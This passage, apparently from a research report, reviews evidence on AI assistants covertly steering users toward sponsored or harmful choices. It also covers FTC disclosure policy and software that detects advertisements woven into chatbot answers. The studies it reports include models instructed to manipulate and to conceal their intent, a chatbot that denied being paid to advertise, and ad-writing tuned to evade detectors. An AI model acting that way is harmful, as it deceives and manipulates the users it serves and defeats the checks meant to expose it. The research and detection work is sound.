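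Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, object that the advisers in the 2005 experiment faced no other pressures. They lost little or nothing by lying, so it is unsurprising that they did. In Deck and Tracy's own experiment, advisers who had reputations to protect described jars of coins to clients. They concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make advice worse, but that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

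The harm to clients is also less certain than the change in advisers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore returned to the subject in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated that study in 2019. A database of replications records the repeat as successful, but both Sah and the original researchers found little or no evidence that disclosure made clients' estimates higher or less accurate, or led clients to discount the advice more.

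A disclosure rule can also work before anyone gives advice. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein found that both mandatory and voluntary disclosure led advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. An adviser who can turn down a commission may prefer to have nothing to disclose. This benefit depends on being able to refuse the conflict, and a company whose business is selling recommendations may not want to stop selling them.

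It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A chatbot earns no commission, so users may feel little obligation to help it get one. The strategic incentive carries over more easily, because an operator who must add a label could tell the assistant to promote the product harder. The experiments show that disclosure is a weak remedy for biased advice, but this is not a good argument for secrecy, because they don't show that hidden bias is safe.

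### The Federal Trade Commission's 2015 policy

US regulators rely heavily on disclosure. In December 2015 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced its policy on advertising that looks like something else, the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016). The policy explains how the agency applies the existing ban on deceptive commercial practices, rather than creating a new law.

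An advertisement is deceptive under the policy if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about its nature or source, and this is likely to affect what they do. The agency looks at the "net impression" of the whole advertisement instead of judging its statements one by one, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough.

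A label can prevent the deception, but only if it is prominent, uses simple, unambiguous language such as "paid advertisement", and reaches people in time. If an advertisement sits among news stories, a label that appears only after the reader clicks on the advertisement is too late.

The final test is whether reasonable consumers recognize the advertisement as advertising, so a label alone is not enough. With Amazeen and Wojdynski's clearest wording, only 12% of readers did. That wording would probably fail the test, even if their strict measure missed some readers who recognized the advertising.

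The agency has long recognised that labels may not prevent some advertising formats from deceiving readers. In 1967 it considered a newspaper column that promoted local restaurants in the style of a feature article. It suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to the column, but warned that an advertisement could copy a news article so exactly that the word would be "meaningless" and readers would still be deceived.

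The policy's section on search engines is the most relevant to AI answers. People expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so a company that is paid to rank a result higher must clearly say so. The same reasoning would seem to apply if a laptop maker paid an apparently independent assistant to recommend the Corvo. It would be harder to apply to the shop's own assistant, because customers may already expect the shop to promote its stock.

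The policy covers only commercial speech, so it might not apply to an assistant that quietly promoted a candidate or a political belief. It also exempts most paid product placements in entertainment, on the grounds that they usually make no factual claim for viewers to believe more strongly. Advice from an assistant is different, since users may well act on a recommendation because they think it is impartial.

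### Advertisements in AI search summaries

Search engines have started to place sponsored content inside the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Liao, Sun and Evans (2026) tested how people respond to it. They randomly assigned 303 people to one of eight versions, with or without a disclosure and with the advertisement in one of four positions.

People were less likely to recognise advertisements placed within the AI summary, even with a disclosure. Lower recognition predicted a greater intention to buy. This matches the persuasion knowledge model, but the study was small, with about 38 people per version. It also measured intentions rather than purchases, and the link between recognition and intention could partly reflect differences between the people who noticed the advertisement and those who didn't.

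This can be consistent with the finding by Eisend and colleagues that disclosure barely affects intention to buy. Their finding concerns showing people a label, while the link in the new study concerns whether people recognise the advertisement. If most people overlook a label, its average effect will be small even if recognising an advertisement puts people off buying.

The older experiments were also designed around advertisements that were separate articles, so one label on the page could apply to everything below the headline. A steered answer may have no such boundary. A shopping chatbot can put "Sponsored" beside a product in a list, but the promotion in the shop's laptop reply runs throughout, and the missing memory figure has no words to label. Labelling the whole reply as an advertisement would cover the omission, but it would also cover the sound advice about price and battery life,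 and it wouldn't show the student which parts to doubt.

Label position was also fixed. Wojdynski and Evans could compare labels at the top, middle and bottom of a page because every reader in a group saw the same layout. Generated answers vary in length, and a recommendation may appear anywhere in them. If the student then asks "So which one should I get?", the assistant can repeat the Corvo recommendation in a new reply, far below the original label. The student might also copy the recommendation into a message to a parent without the label.

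## Do people notice steering by a chatbot, and does it work on them?

In most experiments on covert steering, only a minority of people notice that a chatbot is steering them, and the steering often changes what they choose or believe. The size of the effect depends heavily on the topic and on what the researchers compared the chatbot with. Few of these experiments isolate the effect of dilution, because the researchers seldom required the chatbot to make only accurate statements.

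### Sponsored books

The most realistic evidence comes from a shopping study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books to choose one to keep from 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

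The software randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

About 400 people used each of five versions. The search page listed sponsored books at the top of the results. The simplest chat version also put them first but described every book neutrally. In the "persuasion" version, the researchers instructed the model to nudge people towards the sponsored books. One variation on this added a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the other told the model to hide its intent.

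| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference on its own, but instructing the models to persuade made a very large difference. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

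The label and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant but doesn't rule out an effect. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true effect between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of about 1 point. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. Older research also found that labels inform people more than they change what people plan to do.

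Salvi and colleagues used language models to classify the techniques in the conversations and compared how the assistant described sponsored and unsponsored books. In the ordinary persuasion version, it used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books and linked them to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. It attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

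The caveats and the flat descriptions were most strongly linked to readers choosing a sponsored book. The shop's laptop reply makes the Aldern look worse in much the same way, by mentioning its dim screen and leaving out its memory. Superlatives had no clear link, perhaps because the models used them for nearly every sponsored book. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own techniques and may have used more of them with readers who were already easy to persuade.

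Outright falsehoods were rare, and claims that contradicted the catalogue were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. Favourable claims that the catalogue could not confirm, such as claims about how critics had received a book, were 43 points more common. Some of these may have been true, since a model's training data can include information about popular books. The experiment is therefore close to a test of dilution, but some of the persuasion probably came from exaggeration.

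### How the researchers scored detection

The detection accuracy of 17.9% measures how accurately participants identified sponsored products, not how many people spotted the promotion. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those products that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. Missing a sponsored product didn't lower the score, so someone who named one sponsored book and missed three others would score 100%.

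The average score depends on how many people suspected bias and how accurately they then identified the sponsored products. In the ordinary persuasion version, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored, which gives an average score of 17.9%. With concealment, 14.6% reported bias, and their average accuracy was 68.0%. Most people in both versions did not report bias, but those who did usually knew which book the assistant was promoting.

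Every version promoted the sponsored books in some way, so the experiment can't show how often people suspect an assistant that isn't promoting anything. The search page and the neutral chat come closest to such an assistant. Their scores imply that about 10–12% of people reported bias in those versions, and they were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Under concealment, 14.6% reported bias, only slightly more.

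The 35.1% score in the labelled version looks surprisingly low, since the label was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the question of whether the chatbot was biased. If so, the figure underestimates how many people knew that some books were sponsored. Amazeen and Wojdynski's strict measure of ad recognition had a similar problem.

### The cost of concealment

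Telling the model to hide its intent roughly halved detection accuracy, from 17.9% to 9.5%, but it also reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. The rate expected by chance was 20%, so ordinary persuasion produced about 41 extra sponsored choices per 100 people, and concealed persuasion produced about 21, roughly half as many.

The models hid their intent partly by giving up techniques that worked. The gap between sponsored and other books fell from 65 points to 33 in personalised pitches, from 55 to 38 in caveats, and from 42 to 8 in flat descriptions. When the researchers adjusted for these techniques and other language features, such as length, the difference in sponsored choices between the two versions shrank from 20.5 points to 1.7. Much of the persuasive effect therefore seems to come from the same uneven treatment that gives readers reason to be suspicious.

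A seller therefore benefits from hiding persuasion only if being noticed would cost it money, for example because customers leave or a regulator fines it. Detection thus has some value even when it misses most cases, because a company that fears being caught may tell its assistant to tone down the sales pitch.

But a weaker pitch can still work. People chose sponsored products almost twice as often with concealed persuasion as with the search page, and more than 85% of people reported no bias. A real advertiser could promote products that suit each customer, instead of a random fifth of the catalogue, which would probably make the steering more persuasive and harder to notice.

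The size of the trade-off is uncertain. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and concealed versions in a second study, about two weeks after the first, so they did not randomly assign people between these versions and ordinary persuasion. They also tried only one way of telling a model to be subtle. A model trained to persuade without being noticed might lose less of its effect.

### Did people stand by their choices?

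After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers had predicted that more people would keep it in the chat versions. People who used a chat were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book suited them.

Salvi and colleagues interpret the lack of a difference as a sign that people were truly convinced, since those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money. A more cautious reading is that few people in any version cared much about their choice, since the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar.

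The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, and by 1.2 points on the search page, where the fall was not significant. If 35% had kept their book at first, a fall of 5 points means about one in seven of them changed their minds.

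The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning. They apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the label, such as how hard the assistant had been trying to persuade them. The answers should reflect a real choice, because participants believed they would get the book. The researchers found out only after collecting the data that they could not supply the e-books and would have to pay people the price in cash.

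### Advertisements in ordinary conversations

People also overlook ads when they aren't shopping. In an early test, Zelch and colleagues found that people often missed ads blended into generated search answers (*A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*, 2024).

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied longer conversations with a chatbot they built to work product mentions into its help with tasks such as meal plans, stories and cover letters. It inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and used them to choose and tailor the advertisements. The 179 participants used it for about half an hour and believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. About half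 of each group used GPT-4o, and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

Depending on the group, 67–88% of people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that the mentions were advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. Conversations averaged about eight product mentions, so a company that advertised less often would probably be harder to catch.

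About half of the 58 people who received the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only 4 clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertisements. This was not a reliable way to find out, since one of them complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated its answers as more credible, helpful, convincing and relevant than any other group did, including those who used GPT-4o without advertisements. Ratings were lower when the "Sponsored" link was present. With only about 30 people per group, the exact ranking may be partly due to chance. Still, the result is another reason for developers not to rely on user ratings to detect steering. When asked about advertising later in the survey, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive.

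Tang and colleagues also measured how the advertising instructions affected GPT-4o mini's scores on standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Without advertisements | With advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 29.3% | 28.9% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 30.8% | 28.2% |
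| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 26.0% | 26.9% |

Four benchmark scores fell slightly and two rose. The largest fall, in coding, was about 4 problems out of 164. When an LLM judge scored open-ended conversations in a separate test, the version with advertisements did worse in every category. A judge that scores whole replies may therefore detect more than benchmarks with fixed answers.

This study is also fairly close to dilution, since the chatbot mentioned real products within otherwise ordinary help. Not everything it wrote was accurate, though. In a teacher's cover letter, it added that the applicant used Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials, which the researchers thought was probably an embellishment to advertise the product.

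### Decisions that harm the user

The sponsored books were no worse than the others, so choosing one did little harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could lead people to choices that were bad for them. Its 233 participants were given hypothetical problems with four options each, one good and three harmful. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, where a harmful option might have a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Others chose how to deal with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

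Participants rated a set of options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least 10 turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help them. The other two had the hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 59.6% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant, but 28.3% fits the combined rate reported in the results.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. These figures include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted had started with the good option. The manipulative assistants also made people less likely to move towards the good option.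 In the financial problems, people did so in 31.7% of cases with the neutral assistant, compared with about 5% with either manipulative assistant.

The 61.4% here and the 61.2% who chose sponsored books measure different things. The sponsored-book figure is a share of final choices, about 20% of which would be sponsored by chance. Sabour and colleagues counted changes of preference, and 28.3% of cases changed for the worse even with the neutral assistant.

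The researchers didn't ask participants whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned it anyway. In the financial problems, nobody with the neutral assistant did so, compared with 13.2% of those with the manipulative one and 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. The tactics seem to have made the manipulation more noticeable but not more effective, although the difference in suspicion was only about 5 versus 11 people out of 38 and could be chance. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% in any group voiced suspicion, and the groups did not differ significantly. Most participants in every group called their assistant helpful.

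Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, even without established psychological tactics. But along with the objective, they gave their simpler manipulative assistant the participant's personality traits and told it to consider the vulnerabilities associated with them.

The study is also a poor test of dilution. The researchers classified 3.9% of the tactic-equipped assistant's replies about financial problems as using fabricated information. In each of those problems, one of the harmful options was a product that didn't exist, so no assistant could honestly recommend it.

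### Changing people's minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports much larger experiments, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with a model that had a covert goal of arguing for one side. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. The other had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Of the experiments here, the test of this second version is closest to steering with true statements, although an instruction to be honest doesn't guarantee accurate replies.

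A comparison group read information cards, which were also one-sided, instead of using the chatbot. The results therefore show how much more persuasive a steering chatbot is than one-sided reading material, and may understate its effect compared with balanced advice.

The published counts let us calculate how many people changed sides, out of those who initially disagreed with the position the chatbot or cards promoted.

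| Topic | One-sided cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On finance and policy, the chatbot told not to deceive was much more persuasive than the cards, but on health it was not. Among people who already leaned its way on health, 50% moved substantially further after using the chatbot, compared with 58% after reading the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

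The chatbots had less effect on actions. About 40% of people who discussed a policy with either chatbot were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. In the finance experiments, 60–62% invested a bonus in their chosen strategy, compared with 52%. The chatbots did not significantly affect whether people donated to a campaign group, gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, or asked to consult a financial or health adviser. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

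An LLM judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of policy replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the chatbot without that instruction. Yet the two were about equally good at getting people to switch sides on policy and finance. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion.

The models in the two studies cut back on different techniques, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the trade-off that Salvi and colleagues found. The concealed bookseller made fewer personalised pitches and criticised rival books less, and both techniques seem to work. The chatbot instructed not to deceive made fewer appeals to guilt and fear, and such appeals may put people off. An operator may be able to drop the crudest techniques without losing much persuasive force, unless it also has to treat the alternatives fairly.

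Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The version instructed not to deceive averaged 3.70 on policy and 3.56 on finance, both above the midpoint, even though it was arguing for one side. It averaged only 2.48 on health, where it was least persuasive. Noticing the bias may have protected people, but they also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, which could explain both the low rating and the weaker persuasion.

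### Everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* examined everyday questions people might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. Its 1,035 participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o. The model had a harmful hidden goal, a hidden goal meant to benefit the user, or no hidden goal. In some versions, it also had a profile of the user.

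Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but that figure combines movement in both directions and includes people who talked to a neutral assistant. It doesn't measure manipulation, because talking through a question can change someone's mind without any steering. The direction of the changes is better evidence. People whose assistant had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

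The researchers then scored the conversations automatically, using prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved. Its correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. A detector that recognises manipulative language may still be useful, but its score is a poor guide to how much a conversation changed the user's beliefs.

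The study doesn't isolate the effect of accurate but slanted advice, because the researchers did not check whether the replies were accurate, and the tactics they offered the model included gaslighting (making users doubt their own perceptions). They asked participants how manipulative the assistant had seemed, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can influence people through the text it suggests. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. These participants expressed more of that side's view in their posts, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction.

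Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people writing about other social and political issues. The participants' attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The suggestions had a stronger effect than similar arguments shown as ordinary text, so exposure to the arguments can't fully explain the shift. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

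These suggestions were mostly opinions and arguments, which can be one-sided without being false, so the experiments are evidence about slant. They are weaker evidence about dilution, because participants had not asked for information and the assistant did not mix its opinions with useful answers.

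## Can software find an advertisement woven into an answer?

Software finds these advertisements much more reliably than people do, at least when the advertisement is a passage added to a finished answer. The best detector catches about 99% of them, even in styles absent from its training data. How well these results generalize depends on how researchers made the advertisements.

### Making the test data

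When this research began, no public collection of real advertisements from chatbot answers existed, so researchers made their own by collecting real answers from AI search assistants and having a language model insert a product into some of them. *Commercialized Generative AI* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2023) tested this on a small scale with GPT-4 and the search assistant YouChat. YouChat was able to work Nescafé into a cake recipe. But when asked to mention Nike briefly in a text about Turkey's 2018 election, it cut the election to half a sentence and praised Nike in the rest.

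Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, then built Webis Generated Native Ads 2024, a dataset large enough to train detectors. They chose ten commercial topics, such as banking and holidays, and for each collected up to 500 of the search phrases that advertisers compete for most. They sent every phrase twice to YouChat and twice to Microsoft Copilot, and kept 11,303 English answers of 4 to 12 sentences. They also listed 100 products or brands for each topic, with qualities to praise, and GPT-4 worked suitable ones into the answers. GPT-4 sometimes changed other sentences as well, so the researchers kept only the versions in which a single sentence had changed, which left 6,041 answers with advertisements.

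One of these answers appears in *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, from Touché, which runs yearly competitions for software that deals with arguments and opinions. The user asks about online accounts at Union Bank. The answer explains how to open one, recommends Union Bank Home Loans in its third sentence for "some of the most favorable rates in the market", and then returns to the requirements for an account.

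In *Webis Generated Native Ads 2025*, Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025) released a larger successor dataset, meant for training ad blockers. It uses 9,062 queries and four search assistants (Brave, Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat). The advertised products are more realistic because the researchers took them, and claims about each one, from sponsored search results. Several language models inserted the advertisements into answers, following five sets of instructions. According to *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, the dataset has 44,727 answers, of which 13,996 (31%) contain an advertisement.

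### Classifying pairs of sentences

The detectors that Schmidt and colleagues trained check an answer two neighbouring sentences at a time. A small language model converts each pair into a list of numbers that represents its content. A final layer turns those numbers into a probability that the pair contains an advertisement, and the detector flags the pair if the probability is high enough.

Each advertisement supplies two training examples. The first pairs the sentence containing the advertisement with a neighbouring sentence and is labelled as advertising. The second pairs the original sentence with the same neighbour and is labelled as clean. Since the two examples differ only in what GPT-4 changed, the detector learns to predict whether one sentence would plausibly follow the other in an answer without advertising.

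This avoids the averaging problem, because good advice elsewhere in the answer can't lower the score of the pair that holds the advertisement.

Schmidt and colleagues trained two such detectors from the models MiniLM and MPNet. In a test on all ten topics, MPNet caught 97% of the advertisements with a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of what it flagged was an inserted advertisement. MiniLM caught 91%, with a precision of 99%. The researchers also left each topic out of the training data in turn and tested the detectors on that topic. MPNet still caught at least 93% of the advertisements, although its precision fell to 84% on the topic of holidays. GPT-4, which is now a very old model and had no special training for the task, caught 77% of the advertisements, with a precision of only 48%.

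GPT-4's writing habits made its advertisements somewhat easier for the trained detectors to find. When a product had no natural connection to the answer, GPT-4 often introduced it with a stock phrase. The phrase "for those who" introduced 399 of the advertisements. An advertiser may be able to evade a detector that relies on such phrases by switching to another model.

### Old training data, new advertisements

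Touché tested this in 2025 with a shared task, a competition in which the organisers supply the data and teams submit software. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The teams developed their detectors on the 2024 dataset, and the organisers tested them on 6,748 answers from an early version of the 2025 dataset.

MiniLM, still trained on the 2024 data, now caught only 48% of the advertisements, with a precision of 73%. The best entry caught 76%, with a precision of 79%. Four other entries had a precision of at least 94% but caught fewer than half of the advertisements.

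The new advertisements weren't especially hard to detect. When the organisers trained a sentence-pair detector on the 2025 data, it caught 98% of the advertisements in the same test, with a precision of 95%. The teams' detectors had adapted too closely to the old advertisements. A working ad blocker would therefore need a steady supply of current advertisements to train on, and these could be difficult to collect if companies don't say which answers contain them.

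In another part of the competition, teams wrote answers with advertisements and tried to get them past the organisers' detector. The detector missed only 0.4% of the advertisements from a crude baseline, which added the product and its qualities to the end of the text, but it missed between 8% and 28% of those from the teams' systems. The most successful team had trained its model to favour fluent answers whose advertisements were hard to detect.

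A team from Carnegie Mellon University tuned its ad-writing system to evade its own detector. The detector then caught 23% of the team's advertisements, compared with 66% of those from other teams. Anyone who publishes an ad blocker faces the same problem, because advertisers can tune their advertisements to evade it.

Kiesel and colleagues also read a sample of the advertisements that the organisers' detector had missed. In some, the product was almost the same thing the user had asked about, so it blended in. In others, the product's qualities were spread throughout the answer. Looking at two sentences at a time doesn't help much when each pair contains only a little of the promotion.

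### Labelling individual words

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* introduced a finer-grained method, the token classifier. A token is a word or part of a word. The classifier processes the whole answer at once and computes a list of numbers for each token, based on the token and its context. A final layer uses these numbers to label each token as part of the product's name, part of the advertiser's name, other advertising text, or text outside the advertisement. If every token is labeled as outside, the classifier has found no advertisement in the answer.

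An example from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* shows what the labels look like. A user asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker. The search assistant lists three and closes with a polite sentence. After that sentence, a model has added an advertisement for a tea bottle.

| Words in the answer | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "suits your needs and preferences" | Outside the advertisement |
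| "Cold Brew Tea Bottle" | Product |
| "Bird & Blend Tea Co." | Advertiser |
| "offers a large 750ml capacity" | Other advertising text |

The labels also mark the first token of each name or passage, so the software can separate one from the next.

Labelling each word separately counters dilution. Another 500 words of advice about coffee would not change the fact that "Bird & Blend Tea Co." is an advertiser. Extra words add chances for a false alarm, but the published scores imply that the best token classifier wrongly flagged only about 10 of 4,316 clean answers.

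Wider context probably helps too. The researchers suggest that a token classifier can connect a flattering adjective with the product it describes because it processes the whole answer at once. A sentence-pair detector can make that connection only if both words are in the same pair. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the wider context and how much from the finer labels.

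### Changing the style and the writer

An advertiser who wants to avoid a detector can change the style of its advertisements. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* simulated this with four styles that combine two distinctions from marketing research. An overt advertisement is meant to draw attention, for example through glowing language or by taking up a large share of the answer, while a covert one might mention the product as one option among several. A rational appeal lists features such as price or battery life, while an emotional appeal is meant to evoke feelings such as joy, nostalgia or fear. The shop's laptop reply is closest to the covert, rational style, although the phrase "pleasure to carry" is emotional.

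The researchers made new versions of each of the 1,904 answers in the 2025 test set that contained advertisements. They kept the query, the original answer, the product and the claims about it the same, but changed the style, the language models that wrote the advertisement, or both. The older group of models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the newer group included GPT-5 mini and Llama 4. The detectors had been trained only on the original kind of advertisement.

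The table gives the percentage of advertisements that each detector caught. The four columns for the new styles cover only advertisements written by the newer models. The false-positive rates in the last column are calculated from the published precision and true-positive rates.

| Detector | Original | Overt, emotional | Overt, rational | Covert, emotional | Covert, rational | Clean answers flagged |
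|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence pairs** | | | | | | |
| MiniLM | 93.8 | 93.2 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 62.7 | 1.0 |
| MPNet | 92.6 | 94.9 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 0.3 |
| ModernBERT | 97.7 | 99.2 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 80.8 | 1.6 |
| **Tokens** | | | | | | |
| BERT | 98.3 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 90.5 | 0.6 |
| ModernBERT | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 0.2 |
| **Single sentences** | | | | | | |
| Random forest | 91.4 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 5.3 |
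| Support-vector machine | 81.2 | 72.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 40.4 |

MiniLM detected 93.8% of the advertisements that older models wrote in the original style, but only 62.7% of those that newer models wrote in a covert, rational style. Most of the drop came from the change in style. MiniLM detected 70.9% when the older models used the covert, rational style and 87.1% when the newer models used the original one.

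The detection rate of the best token classifier, a version of ModernBERT, hardly changed. It caught 99.8% of the original advertisements and 98.9% of the covert, rational ones. Its lowest score was 98.8%, on covert, emotional advertisements, where it missed 22 of 1,904, compared with 3 of the original kind. A sentence-pair detector built on a closely related version of ModernBERT caught only 80.8% of the covert, rational advertisements, so the choice of language model doesn't explain the token classifier's success.

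Overt advertisements were easier to detect than covert ones in all 28 of the researchers' comparisons, and significantly so in 26. Emotional advertisements were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28. The researchers suggest that this is because an emotional story needs extra vocabulary, which gives a detector more evidence. This is a problem for the laptop buyer, because an accurate comparison of weight, price and battery life is the kind of pitch that is hardest to detect.

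A determined advertiser could probably evade detection more often than these tests suggest. The newer writing models were not the strongest available at the time. The researchers also didn't train a writing model specifically to get past the token classifier, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team had trained one to get past its own detector.

### Cutting the advertisement out

An ad blocker has to locate the advertisement, which is harder than detecting that there is one. In the original advertisements, ModernBERT marked the exact boundaries of 81.8% of the product names, advertiser names and other advertising passages. In covert, rational advertisements written by the newer models, the figure was 69.4%. This measure is strict, since one word too many or too few counts as a miss. But a blocker that makes such mistakes may leave part of the advertisement in the answer or delete useful advice.

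Touché included this in its 2026 competition, which uses the 2025 dataset for training. Teams could enter software that classifies answers, marks the advertising passages, or rewrites an answer without them. Human annotators and an LLM judge rate the rewritten answers for fluency, relevance and correctness. In the tea bottle example, a good rewrite ends after the coffee makers. Deleting a passage would not fix the laptop reply, because the student would still not know about the memory.

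### Detectors light enough for a phone

Ad blockers would ideally run on the user's own device, so the researchers also tested two methods that need much less computing power. Both classify one sentence at a time and flag the answer if any sentence looks like advertising.

A random forest classifies by combining the votes of many decision trees. Here the trees used only which words were present in the sentence, not their order. The forest caught 91.4% of the original advertisements, nearly as many as MPNet, but only 43.0% of the covert, rational ones written by the newer models. It had learned the vocabulary of particular advertisements, so it missed many that used different words.

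The support-vector machine draws a boundary between advertising and other sentences. Its input was the average of the numbers representing each word, so a product name in a long sentence counted for little, which is the dilution problem on a smaller scale. The support-vector machine caught about half of the covert, rational advertisements and flagged about 40% of clean answers, which would make it useless as an ad blocker. A list of 200 telltale words did worse than either method.

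The researchers think the random forest could still be useful against advertisements like those it was trained on, since some phones can't run the larger models. A company could also run the detector on its own servers, but users would then have to send it their conversations.

### What made these advertisements findable

Every advertisement in the Webis datasets promotes a product, service or brand by name. A token classifier learns to label three kinds of advertising text, and two of them are names. An answer that steers the reader towards a tax cut or away from a vaccine may contain no such names. The classifier might still recognise promotional language, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to reach 99%.

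The advertisements are also easy to locate. A model added each one to an existing answer, so the researchers could record exactly where it began and ended. The shop's assistant had no clean reply to start from, and its instruction shaped the whole reply, so it is unclear which words a training label should mark as advertising. For example, "weighs 400 grams less" could be part of the advertisement, but the same fact appears in the clean reply.

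"Clean" also has a narrow meaning in these datasets. The researchers inserted no advertising, but the original answer may already have been promotional. Schmidt and colleagues asked three people to judge 50 answers that were labelled clean but that GPT-4 had flagged as containing advertising. The annotators did not know the labels, and in 26 cases most of them agreed with GPT-4. The search assistants had sometimes copied the tone of company websites.

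Some apparent false alarms are therefore correct. More seriously, training on these labels teaches a detector to accept promotion that arrives through search results. If a company flooded the web with posts for chatbots to repeat, its product would appear in the "clean" answers.

The detectors learned more than a list of brands. No advertisement appeared in both the training and test data, so a detector couldn't succeed just by memorising products. The best token classifier also still worked when both the style and the writer were unfamiliar, which is good evidence that it recognises inserted promotion in general. But every test used the same basic procedure for inserting the promotion.

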